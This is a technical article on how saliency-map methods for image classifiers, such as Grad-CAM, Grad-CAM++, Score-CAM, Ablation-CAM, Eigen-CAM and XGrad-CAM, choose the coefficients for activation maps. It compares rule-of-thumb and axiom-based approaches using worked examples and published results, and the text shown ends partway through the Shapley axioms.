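# Heuristic and principled coefficients in saliency maps for image classifiers

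## What the coefficients in a classifier's heatmap are

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "train" or "potted plant". A saliency map, or heatmap, is an image-shaped grid of scores meant to show which regions of the picture mattered to the classifier's output. People usually view it as a coloured overlay on the picture, and use it to check whether a classifier relies on the object itself or on something that often appears with it. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and the heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the image search results used to build the training set, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

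Many classifier heatmaps are weighted sums. For each picture, the network produces hundreds of small grids of numbers. The heatmap method multiplies each grid by a number, its coefficient, and adds the results. Researchers disagree about how to choose the coefficients.

### From picture to score

Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which slide small learned filters over the image. At each position a filter returns a number, its activation, which is high where the image contains the pattern the filter detects. One filter's activations over the whole image form a grid called an activation map, or channel. Later layers apply their own filters to the previous layer's maps, so the patterns become more complex with depth, while the grids become coarser. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) adapts a standard network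 called VGGnet. The adapted network's last convolutional layer has 1,024 channels, each a grid of 14 by 14 cells. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels, though its activation also depends on the surrounding pixels.

The head is the part of the network between the chosen activation maps and the class scores. It outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A final function, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probability of "train" can therefore rise because the logit for "bus" fell, with no new evidence for a train. For this reason, most of the methods below explain the logit, or at least start from it.

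Several of them also need the gradient of the logit. For a single activation, the gradient is the rate at which the logit changes when that activation increases by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. It measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. Draelos and Carin (2020) illustrate the difference in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* with a plain regression, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient for x₁ is w₁ in every example, but x₁ contributes w₁x₁ to y, which varies with the value of x₁.

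The gradient of a curved function can also mislead, because it describes only how the function behaves close to one point. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The function rises by about 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, so x has a large effect, but the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034 because the curve has flattened there. This flattening is called saturation.

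### The common formula

Nearly all the methods that combine activation maps share one recipe:

map = ReLU( α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₙAₙ )

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the activation maps of one layer, and α₁ to αₙ are their coefficients for the chosen class. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The method then enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image (upsampling) and rescales it so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 (min-max normalisation).

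Heatmaps usually use the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues expected it to offer the best compromise between complex patterns and spatial detail, since fully connected layers lose spatial information. They added the ReLU to keep only the evidence in favour of a class. They found that without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well.

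The network, the image and the layer together determine the activation maps. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (Jung and Oh, 2021) points out that only the coefficients then remain to be chosen. Because the heatmap is normalised, only their relative sizes matter, and doubling every coefficient leaves the heatmap unchanged. Normalisation also hides how strong the evidence was, so a heatmap for a class with a low score can look as bright as one for a class with a high score.

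### Class activation mapping

The original method of this family left nothing to choose. Zhou and colleagues called it class activation mapping, or CAM, and built it for networks with a particularly simple head. That head first replaces each activation map by its mean, an operation called global average pooling. A single linear layer then multiplies each mean by a learned weight, one per channel and class, and adds the products and a constant, the bias. With *b* for the bias and *w*ₖ for the weight of channel *k*:

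logit = b + Σₖ wₖ · mean(Aₖ)

CAM uses those same weights as coefficients. The reason is a small piece of algebra. A mean is a sum over locations divided by their number, and the order of two sums does not matter, so

logit − b = Σₖ wₖ · mean(Aₖ) = mean over locations of ( Σₖ wₖAₖ )

The bracket on the right is the heatmap. Its mean equals the logit minus the bias, and each cell holds that location's share of the score, up to a constant factor. (Zhou and colleagues wrote the pooling as a sum and set the bias to zero, which they found made little or no difference to accuracy. In their notation the heatmap's sum is the logit. The version with the mean is in Selvaraju and colleagues.)

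In a made-up example with a grid of four cells, three channels respond to engines, rails and foliage. Their weights for the class "train" are 3, 2 and −1, and the bias is 0.5.

| Cell | Engine channel | Rail channel | Foliage channel | Heatmap value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
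| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The logit is 0.5 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 4.5, and the heatmap's mean is 4, which is the logit minus the constant term 0.5. Replacing the weights 3 and 2 with 1 and 6 lowers the engine cell to 4, raises the rail cells to 12, and moves the brightest region from the engine to the track. The network has not changed, but the heatmap's mean is now 6, which no longer corresponds to anything the network computed.

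This property, that the attributed amounts add up to the score minus a baseline score, is called completeness. In CAM it holds over locations, and the baseline is the bias, which is the score when every activation is zero. It holds only for the raw map, because a ReLU would change the −4 in the table to 0 and raise the mean to 5. The original CAM had no ReLU.

The method required a particular architecture, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace the fully connected layers of existing networks with pooling and one linear layer, then retrain them on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The share of wrong first guesses rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, an older network. They had to add two convolutional layers to AlexNet to reduce its share to 44.9%.

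### Why a deeper head leaves the coefficients open

Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the later networks that have the simple head by design. The original VGG does not have it. Several layers with ReLUs in between separate VGG's activation maps from the logit, so no single number links a channel to a class, and the weights that CAM needs do not exist. The same is true of a ResNet when the heatmap comes from an earlier layer, because the later convolutional layers then count as part of the head.

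Why not simply work out what each channel contributed? Because with a nonlinear head that question has several reasonable answers. Take an invented head with two channels, whose means are both 1, and let

logit = ReLU( 5 · mean(A₁) + 2 · mean(A₂) − 3 ) = 4

Here are three ways of giving each channel a number.

| Rule | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the logit with respect to the channel's mean | 5 | 2 | 7 |
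| Fall in the logit when the channel goes to zero | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is a player's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the players can join a game. Here the players are the channels and the payoff is the logit. Channel 1 adds 2 to the logit if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 3.

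None of the three rules contains a mistake, but they produce different heatmaps. The ratio between the channels is 2.5 to 1 by the gradient, 2 to 1 by removal and 3 to 1 by the Shapley value, and normalisation preserves only ratios. Without the ReLU in this head, all three rules would return 5 and 2, but only because the means are 1. With a linear head and other means, the gradient rule gives the weight while the other two give the weight times the mean, so one still has to choose between measuring sensitivity and measuring contribution.

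Some heads skip the pooling and give every cell of every activation map its own weight. An activation in the top left corner may then count for a class while the same activation in the bottom right counts against it. A single coefficient per channel cannot represent this difference. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) therefore allows a coefficient in the common formula to be either a single number or a grid of numbers.

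### Faithful, well placed or convincing

Researchers have used at least three easily confused standards to judge whether one set of coefficients is better than another.

A heatmap is faithful if it reflects what the model used for its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, illustrates the difference with a text generator that learns to write explanations from human-written ones. Its explanations will sound good but might not describe the model. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when explanations have legal consequences. Selvaraju and colleagues also see a tension between faithfulness and readability, since a complete description of the network would be perfectly faithful but unreadable.

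Localisation is how well a heatmap matches the position of the object. It is easy to measure because many image collections have boxes drawn around the objects. Zhou and colleagues mainly tested localisation. They kept the part of the map above 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. With some hand-tuned rules for picking boxes, their best network had a localisation error of 37.1% on the ImageNet test set, against 34.2% for an AlexNet trained on drawn boxes. That is impressive for a network trained without boxes, but it does not show whether the map marks what the network relied on.

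Draelos and Carin object to judging a heatmap by how well it fits a box around the object. If a model recognises trains by the tracks, a faithful heatmap highlights the tracks and scores badly against a box around the train. Penalising the heatmap for this assumes that the model always relies on the right object, which is what the heatmap is supposed to check. Sarpong and Commey add the reverse case, in which a map fits the box perfectly although the model relied on something outside it. A poor fit can reveal something about the model, rather than the map, but only if the map is already known to be faithful.

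How could anyone know that? Nobody can draw the regions a network used by hand; if people could, Draelos and Carin remark, there would be no need for explanation methods. They conclude that only a mathematical proof will do. Most other researchers in this field measure instead. They cover or reveal parts of the image according to the heatmap and watch the model's confidence, meaning its softmax probability for the class. Four such masking scores recur throughout the literature:

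- Average drop is the mean percentage fall in confidence when the image is multiplied by its heatmap, so that a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as 50% and a rise as zero; lower is better.
- Increase in confidence is the percentage of images for which that multiplication makes the confidence go up; higher is better.
- Insertion is the area under the confidence curve as pixels are added to an empty or blurred picture, highest heatmap score first; higher is better.
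- Deletion is the area under the confidence curve as pixels are removed from the full picture in that same order; lower is better.

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues proposed the first two scores in *Grad-CAM++* (2017). They wanted to replace comparison with bounding boxes, because a heatmap can match a box without showing what drove the classifier's decision. Insertion and deletion come from *RISE* (2018), which builds heatmaps from random masks. The value of these scores is disputed, partly because Poppi and colleagues obtained an almost perfect average drop with a map that highlights nearly the whole image.

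### Four views on choosing the coefficients

Jung and Oh complain that most methods set their coefficients by heuristic conjecture. A coefficient is heuristic if it is set by a plausible rule that nobody has derived from stated requirements, and principled if it follows from such requirements or from an explicit objective. Researchers have taken four main positions on how to choose coefficients.

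Selvaraju and colleagues take the rule-of-thumb view, which is to choose a sensible rule and judge it by its results. Their rule, Grad-CAM, averages the gradient over each activation map. Jung and Oh take the axiomatic view, as does *Shap-CAM* (2022). This view starts with the properties that a fair division of the score among channels must have and derives the coefficients from them, typically as Shapley values. Draelos and Carin hold the location-by-location view, that each cell of each activation map needs its own weight rather than a single number per channel. The fitting view treats the coefficients as unknowns and uses an optimiser to search, often separately for each image, for the values that do best on a measured goal such as the model's confidence in the masked picture.

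## Coefficients set by rules of thumb and judged by results

The case for setting coefficients by a rule of thumb is mostly practical. On this view, a rule needs no derivation if it gives good results. Selvaraju and colleagues offered Grad-CAM as a way to make "existing state-of-the-art deep models interpretable without altering their architecture", whereas CAM had required people to rebuild and retrain a network before they could explain it. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass, which runs the image through the network to get the scores, and part of a backward pass, which works back from a score to the gradients. It therefore typically takes about a tenth of the computation of methods that classify many altered copies of the image. Its maps differ by class, so in a picture of a cat and a dog the map for "cat" highlights the cat. The method had also already exposed the gender shortcut in the doctor-and-nurse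 classifier.

Ten years later, Grad-CAM is still a standard recommendation. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) survey more than 100 studies of AI for microscope slides and recommend CAM and Grad-CAM for showing where a model focused. More exact methods can take hours on a single slide, which they think forces most researchers to use "fast but low-fidelity alternatives" such as Grad-CAM. They advise reporting a gradient-based method together with one that alters the input and measures the change in the output, and describing any disagreement between the two.

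### Grad-CAM: the mean gradient

Write *y* for the logit of the chosen class, *Z* for the number of cells in an activation map, and *g*ₖ(i, j) for the gradient of *y* with respect to the cell (i, j) of channel *k*. The Grad-CAM coefficient is the mean of these gradients over the map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ gₖ(i, j)

On a network with the simple head, this rule reproduces CAM. Each cell influences the logit only through the channel's mean, so the logit's gradient is *w*ₖ/Z at every cell, and the average is the same. Normalisation removes the factor 1/Z because all channels share it. On deeper heads the gradients vary from cell to cell, and the average is a rule of thumb.

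Selvaraju and colleagues supported Grad-CAM with experiments. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM had a localisation error of 56.5% with an unmodified VGG-16, against 57.2% for CAM on a rebuilt version of the network and 61.1% for a map made from pixel gradients. CAM did slightly better when each method could draw boxes for the network's five top guesses (45.1% against 46.4%), but the rebuilt network classified images less accurately.

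To test faithfulness, the researchers covered patches of each image one at a time and recorded how much the score changed. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between these changes and the map averaged 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM, and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a sharper map built from pixel gradients. Grad-CAM had the highest correlation, but a perfect match would score 1, so its agreement with the reference the researchers chose was weak. They also had no network known to ignore part of the image, which would have given the test a definite right answer.

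The human studies used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by guided backpropagation to add fine detail. In the first, 43 crowd workers saw visualisations for pictures with two kinds of object and named the object each visualisation was for. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. In the second, 54 workers compared VGG-16 with the less accurate AlexNet on images both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour VGG-16, the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The first result is good evidence that the Grad-CAM part helps people tell classes apart. The second is weaker evidence for Grad-CAM, since workers already favoured the better network with guided backpropagation alone.

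The researchers also tried several variations on the rule and compared their localisation errors, this time using a single crop of each image:

| Variant | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 59.65% |
| Without the final ReLU | 74.98% |
| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19% |
| Largest gradient instead of the mean | 59.96% |
| Backward pass that keeps only positive gradients at positive activations | 59.14% |

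The final ReLU clearly matters. Using the largest gradient instead of the mean as the coefficient changes the score by 0.3 points. Absolute values scored best, but Selvaraju and colleagues kept the plain mean. The maps with absolute values looked a bit worse, and most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so the score hardly measures how well a map distinguishes classes.

Others who choose coefficients by results have also been willing to overrule a metric by eye. *Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) warns that insertion and deletion should never replace visual assessment, which it calls the "golden standard" for comparing heatmaps. This is a sensible precaution against a misleading score, but a person looking at a heatmap can judge only whether it is plausible, not whether it is faithful.

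### Grad-CAM++: a weighted sum of positive gradients

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole activation map, so a pattern that covers few cells gets a small coefficient. Chattopadhyay and colleagues illustrate this with three maps of 80 cells each, which respond to different parts or copies of an object. The first is active in 15 cells, the second in 4 and the third in 2, and the gradient is 1 in every active cell and 0 elsewhere. The coefficients are therefore 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the two smaller patterns almost vanish from the heatmap, although all three are evidence for the class. The researchers think this is why Grad-CAM tends to miss some dogs in a picture of several, or to highlight only part of an animal.

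Their remedy, Grad-CAM++, gives every gradient its own inner weight β and drops the negative gradients:

αₖ = Σ βₖ(i, j) · ReLU( gₖ(i, j) )

In the example, setting β to one divided by the number of active cells would give each map a coefficient of 1. The formula that Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive for general use is different. In a simplified form that is equivalent wherever the gradient is not zero, it reads:

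βₖ(i, j) = 1 / ( 2 + gₖ(i, j) · sum(Aₖ) )

Here sum(Aₖ) is the total activation of the channel. If the active cells in the example all have activation 1, the inner weights are 1/17, 1/6 and 1/4, and the coefficients are about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5. Their ratio is much more even than 15 to 4 to 2. The method still needs only one forward and one backward pass.

Grad-CAM++ also scored better than Grad-CAM. On ImageNet with VGG-16, its average drop was 36.8%, against 46.6% for Grad-CAM. Thirteen people with no background in the field compared the two methods on 250 images, giving 110 points to Grad-CAM++, 56 to Grad-CAM and 84 to "same". The gain was much smaller on ResNet-50, where the average drop fell from 30.4% to 28.9%.

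### Where the gain of Grad-CAM++ comes from

*Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2022) finds that the derivation of Grad-CAM++ does not determine the method's inner weights, though the page of calculus in that derivation can make the method look principled.

The derivation starts from a property of CAM, that the class score equals the sum over channels of each channel's coefficient times its total activation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues substitute their formula for αₖ into that equation and solve for β. But each class has only one equation, with an unknown β for every cell of every channel. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 channels of 14 by 14 cells, so the equation has 100,352 unknowns and infinitely many solutions.

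Chattopadhyay and colleagues reach a single answer by differentiating both sides twice while treating β as a constant, although β depends on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving αx = x² for α by differentiating both sides with α held fixed, which gives α = 2x instead of the correct α = x. They also show that the derivatives would be missing some terms even if β were constant.

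Finally, Chattopadhyay and colleagues take *e* to the power of the logit to get a class score that can be differentiated repeatedly. Their argument would work equally well with any positive multiple λ of the logit in the exponent, but the formula would then have λ in front of its second term and produce different weights.

Lerma and Lucas then computed the inner weights for 10,000 images with VGG-16. Apart from zeros and outliers, the values cluster near 1/2, because gₖ(i, j) · sum(Aₖ) is usually small compared with the 2 it is added to. In one sample image, most values of that product lay between −0.2 and 0.15. The simple head shows why small values are expected. With that head, the product equals *w*ₖ · mean(Aₖ), which is one channel's contribution to the logit, and hundreds of channels contribute to the same logit.

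A constant β defeats the purpose of the method. If every inner weight is 1/2, each coefficient is half the sum of the positive gradients, and the coefficients for the maps with 15, 4 and 2 active cells are again in the ratio 15 to 4 to 2. The method is then Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero, which Lerma and Lucas call Grad-CAM⁺. They found that some software already used this rule under the name Grad-CAM, so published comparisons with "Grad-CAM" may not all concern the same rule.

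Across the 10,000 images, the inner weights had outliers ranging from about −1.4 million to 559,000, because the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero. Lerma and Lucas rightly call the formula numerically unstable, but this should rarely affect the heatmap. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so the denominator can fall below 2 only where the gradient is negative, and in those cells the ReLU in the coefficient formula multiplies the weight by zero.

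To compare the methods, they multiplied each image by its heatmap and measured the network's confidence in the correct class for the resulting image. They divided the confidence under one method by the confidence under the other, and took the geometric mean of this ratio over 4,219 images that the network had originally classified correctly with a confidence above 0.5. A mean above 1 indicates that the first method did better.

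| Comparison | Gradients of the logit | Gradients of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM⁺ against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM⁺ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Grad-CAM++ beat plain Grad-CAM by about a quarter (first row), which is a fair defense of the method if rules are judged by their results, whatever is wrong with the derivation. Lerma and Lucas accept the improvement but argue that most of it comes from the ReLU, which drops the negative gradients. On a logarithmic scale, this step accounts for about 70% of the gain in the first column and over 90% in the second.

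"Equivalent" is a little strong for the first column. The ratio averages 1.06 but varies a good deal between images, from roughly 0.7 to 1.6 within one standard deviation. With gradients of the probability, the range is only about 0.9 to 1.13, so the two methods are nearly interchangeable.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues had come close to the same finding. When they ran Grad-CAM++ on the Pascal VOC 2007 images without the ReLU that restricts it to positive gradients, the average drop rose from 19.5% to 32.4%, worse than plain Grad-CAM's 28.5%. They concluded that the positive gradients are critical. The experiment may overstate their importance, since removing the ReLU also allows the enormous inner weights to affect the heatmap.

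Chattopadhyay and colleagues ignore negative gradients because positive ones mark features that raise the class score, and Lerma and Lucas suggest that negative ones come from features of another class. But on a network with the simple head, a channel with a negative weight lowers the logit, and CAM subtracts it, so leaving it out makes the heatmap a less exact account of the logit. Leaving it out also tends to make the map larger, and larger maps can score better on average drop. Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked for this by keeping the same share of pixels from both methods' maps, and report that Grad-CAM++ did at least as well at every share.

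### Why some researchers gave up gradients

The curve 1 − e^(−5x) in the previous section showed saturation in a single input. In a network it often involves several channels at once. Take an invented head with two channels that detect the same thing, whose means are both 1, and let

logit = min( 1, mean(A₁) + mean(A₂) )

The logit is 1, and it would stay 1 if either mean changed slightly. Both gradients are therefore zero, and so are the Grad-CAM coefficients. The heatmap is blank, even though the whole score came from these two channels.

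*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons to stop using gradients. The first is saturation, which it attributes to flat stretches of the functions inside the network, including the region where a ReLU returns zero. The second is what it calls false confidence. For one image, Grad-CAM assigned coefficients of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021 to three activation maps. When the researchers gave the network only the region that each map highlights, the map with the largest coefficient raised the class score least.

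This second argument is less convincing. A Grad-CAM coefficient measures sensitivity rather than contribution, so a channel can have a high coefficient and still contribute little. Showing the network a region of the picture also differs from changing one channel. Neither objection affects the saturation argument.

### Score-CAM: mask the image with each map

Score-CAM measures what the network does with a part of the image. For each channel, the procedure is:

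1. Enlarge the activation map to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Call the result *H*ₖ.
2. Multiply the image *X* by *H*ₖ, which darkens everything outside the places where the channel is active.
3. Run the masked image through the network and subtract the score of a baseline image *X*_b, such as a black one:

Sₖ = f( X · Hₖ ) − f( X_b )

The published algorithm then turns these numbers into coefficients with a softmax over the channels, αₖ = e^(Sₖ) / Σ e^(Sₘ), so that they are all positive and sum to 1. This requires one forward pass per channel, plus the pass that produces the activation maps, or more than 500 passes for the last layer of VGG-16.

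Even here, the researchers made choices by looking at example maps. They used softmax outputs instead of raw logits because, on a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "cat" highlighted both animals with logits but distinguished them with softmax outputs.

Wang and colleagues report an average drop in confidence of 31.5% for Score-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet images, against 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 45.5% for Grad-CAM++. Confidence rose on 30.6% of the images with Score-CAM, compared with 19.6% with Grad-CAM. These differences are large, but both scores favor Score-CAM because they are obtained by masking the image and measuring the classifier's confidence, which is also how Score-CAM chooses its coefficients.

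Score-CAM's coefficient for a channel depends only on the shape of its activation map, because only the shape enters the mask. Two channels that are active in the same places therefore get the same coefficient, even if the head uses one as evidence for the class and the other as evidence against it. The coefficient measures whether the region supports the class, not how the network uses the channel.

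Masking makes other rules easy to devise. Englebert and colleagues propose the reverse of Score-CAM's coefficient. They cover the places where the channel is active and measure how far the confidence falls. They also propose a version that adds this fall to the rise that Score-CAM measures.

### Ablation-CAM: remove each map

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, also avoid gradients, but they leave the image alone and intervene in the network. They set one activation map to zero, recompute the class score *y*ₖ, and use the fall as the coefficient. Up to a factor that all channels share,

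αₖ = y − yₖ

This fall is one of the marginal contributions that a Shapley value averages, so it roughly approximates that value. The method also needs one pass per channel, but a program can store the chosen layer's activations and rerun only the head, which is just a few layers in VGG-16.

On the simple head, removing channel *k* lowers the logit by *w*ₖ · mean(Aₖ). Ablation-CAM multiplies the activation map by this amount, which counts the channel's strength twice, so the result is not CAM. Grad-CAM does better in this respect, at least on this kind of network, the only one for which there is an agreed answer.

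Ablation also does not fully avoid saturation. In the example with two identical channels, removing either one leaves the logit at 1, so both coefficients are zero, as they are with gradients. *FD-CAM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection about real networks, where many channels in a layer are close copies of one another. Setting one to zero hardly changes the score because the others still carry the feature.

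Their solution is to switch channels in groups. For each channel they find the 5% of channels whose maps are most similar. They measure how much the score falls when the whole group is off and how high it is when only that group is on, and average the two. They then combine this number with the Grad-CAM coefficient, because they found that maps based on scores alone distinguish classes less well. In a photograph that the network calls a dog with 97% confidence and a cat with 0.7%, for example, hiding things hardly changes the score for "cat". (Wang and colleagues had shown Score-CAM picking out a cat to which the network gave only 0.2%, so single pictures point both ways.)

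The combination is entirely a rule of thumb. It rescales both numbers to the range 0 to 1, multiplies the gradient coefficient by *e* to the power of the other, and subtracts 0.5, a constant the researchers chose by experiment.

Li and colleagues also ran the earlier methods on the same 2,000 ImageNet images and the same VGG-16, which makes their scores easier to compare than numbers from separate papers:

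| Method | Extra passes after the first forward pass | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 partial backward | 0.536 | 0.112 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 partial backward | 0.532 | 0.109 |
| Score-CAM | 1 forward per channel | 0.542 | 0.106 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 through the head per channel | 0.550 | 0.101 |
| FD-CAM | 1 partial backward, 2 through the head per channel | 0.553 | 0.100 |

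The ranking roughly follows the amount of computation each method needs, but the differences are small. Score-CAM's average drop was a third lower than Grad-CAM's in the test by Wang and colleagues, but its insertion score here is about 1% better. Grad-CAM++ is slightly ahead of Grad-CAM on deletion and slightly behind on insertion. Insertion and deletion depend only on how a heatmap ranks the pixels, whereas average drop also depends on the map's overall brightness. Some of the improvement in average drop with Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM may therefore come from brighter maps.

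### Eigen-CAM: leave the class out

The last of these rules does not use the class score at all. Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, arrange the activations of a layer in a matrix *O* with one row per location and one column per channel. They then apply singular value decomposition, a standard technique that splits a matrix into patterns ordered by how much of it each one accounts for:

O = U Σ Vᵀ, map = O · v₁

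The vector v₁ is the first column of *V*, also called the first principal component. Its entries, one per channel, are the coefficients. The method requires one forward pass and the decomposition, but no backward pass.

Muhammad and Yeasin see it as an advantage that Eigen-CAM's maps don't depend on a class. They argue that gradient methods implicitly assume the classifier is right, whereas a network can detect the right features and still misclassify the image in its last layers. In one of their examples, VGG-16 labeled a picture "dogsled" and gave "collie" only 13%, but Eigen-CAM still highlighted the collie. When they altered images imperceptibly to make the network misclassify them, the Grad-CAM maps changed but the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost the same.

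Eigen-CAM had a lower localisation error on ImageNet than Grad-CAM with both VGG-16 (47.7% against 56.5%) and GoogLeNet (46.3% against 74.3%). With ResNet-101, CAM did better than Eigen-CAM (48.3% against 55.3%). The comparison is not quite like for like, because Muhammad and Yeasin evaluated Eigen-CAM on all images but took most of the competing figures from an earlier paper, where they covered only correctly classified images.

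Replacing the head of the network leaves the Eigen-CAM map unchanged, whatever the new head predicts. The map also cannot explain why an altered image received a new label, because the map did not change with the label. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) notes that Eigen-CAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction.

*CAManim* (2023), which compares heatmap methods across the layers of a network, shows Eigen-CAM highlighting the dog in a picture of a dog and a cat when the class of interest is the cat. Eigen-CAM works well on pictures with a single subject. When there are several, the user has to decide which principal component belongs to which class, and so has to know the answer beforehand.

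A map that ignores the class can beat Grad-CAM at localisation because most ImageNet pictures have a single subject. This is a problem for anyone who wants to choose coefficients by their results, because a rule that contains no information about the decision does better on the score that Selvaraju and colleagues used to settle the details of Grad-CAM.

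## Coefficients derived from axioms about channels

Jung and Oh first state the properties that coefficients should have, then work out which coefficients have them. Unless someone has stated what a coefficient should measure, a rule can only be judged by its score, and Eigen-CAM's success at localisation shows how easily a rule can score well by doing the wrong thing.

Researchers call such properties axioms. Sarpong and Commey use them as their main tool for comparing methods, because a claim like "this method satisfies completeness" can be proved and does not depend on which pictures someone tested. They add that when two methods disagree about a picture, the question of which is correct usually amounts to which axioms one prefers. Researchers who derive heatmaps from axioms do not all apply the axioms to the same quantity.

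### XGrad-CAM: two requirements for the heatmap

*Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) starts from two axioms. Here *y* is the logit, *y*ₖ is the logit after setting channel *k* to zero, and sum(Aₖ) is the channel's total activation.

Sensitivity: αₖ · sum(Aₖ) = y − yₖ for every channel

Conservation: Σ αₖ · sum(Aₖ) = y

The product αₖ · sum(Aₖ) is the total amount that channel *k* adds to the heatmap before the final ReLU. Under the sensitivity axiom, this amount equals how much the logit falls when the channel is removed. Under the conservation axiom, the amounts from all the channels add up to the logit, so the heatmap before the ReLU satisfies completeness over locations with a baseline score of zero.

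With *n* channels there are *n* + 1 equations for *n* coefficients, and they usually conflict. Take again the invented head ReLU( 5 · mean(A₁) + 2 · mean(A₂) − 3 ), where both means are 1 and the logit is 4. Removing channel 1 lowers the logit by 4 and removing channel 2 lowers it by 2, so the amounts would have to total 6 by sensitivity and 4 by conservation. Fu and colleagues therefore look for the coefficients that violate the axioms least, which means minimising

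Σ | y − yₖ − αₖ · sum(Aₖ) | + | y − Σ αₖ · sum(Aₖ) |

To solve this, they use a property of networks whose nonlinear steps are ReLUs. Close to any given input, such a network behaves like a linear function. The logit is therefore the sum of every gradient times its activation, plus a leftover term that comes from the biases:

y = Σₖ Σ gₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j) + leftover

A similar equation gives the fall *y* − *y*ₖ as gradient times activation summed over channel *k* alone, plus a different leftover. Fu and colleagues treat both leftovers as small and drop them. The conflict then disappears, and a single formula satisfies all the equations:

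αₖ = Σ gₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j) / sum(Aₖ)

The XGrad-CAM coefficient for a channel is the average of its gradients weighted by the activation in each cell, so cells where the channel is inactive do not count. Grad-CAM uses the plain mean of the gradients. If a channel is active in one cell out of four, with a gradient of 4 there and −1 in the other three, its coefficient is 4 under XGrad-CAM and 0.25 under Grad-CAM.

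Dropping the leftovers is the weak step. In the invented head, gradient times activation adds up to 7, so the leftover is −3, nearly as large in magnitude as the logit. XGrad-CAM then gives the same ratio of 5 to 2 as Grad-CAM and violates both axioms. In the saturated head from the previous section, min(1, mean(A₁) + mean(A₂)), the gradients are zero, the leftover is the entire logit, and the heatmap is blank. The derivation still covers this head, since min(1, x) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Jung and Oh also object that the derivation covers only networks built with ReLUs.

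Fu and colleagues report that, despite the approximation, XGrad-CAM comes closer than Grad-CAM to satisfying both axioms. They also prove that CAM, Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and XGrad-CAM coincide on networks with the simple head. For Ablation-CAM, this requires dividing the fall in the logit by the channel's total activation, as the sensitivity axiom implies. The division stops Ablation-CAM from counting the channel's strength twice, a problem that also arises with Shapley values.

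### The Shapley value in a game between two channels

Jung and Oh treat the channels as players in a game. A channel is either present, with its original activations, or absent, with every activation at zero. The payoff is the logit that the head returns for the channels that are present. For the invented head, the payoffs are:

| Channels present | Logit |
|---|---|
| None | ReLU(−3) = 0 |
| Channel 1 only | ReLU(5 − 3) = 2 |
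| Channel 2 only | ReLU(2 − 3) = 0 |
| Both | ReLU(5 + 2 − 3) = 4 |

The two channels together earn 4, and the problem is how to divide it. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the payoff with all players minus the payoff with none.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same value.
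- Null player: a player who never changes the payoff receives nothing.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two simpler games, a player's value is the sum of that player's values in the two.

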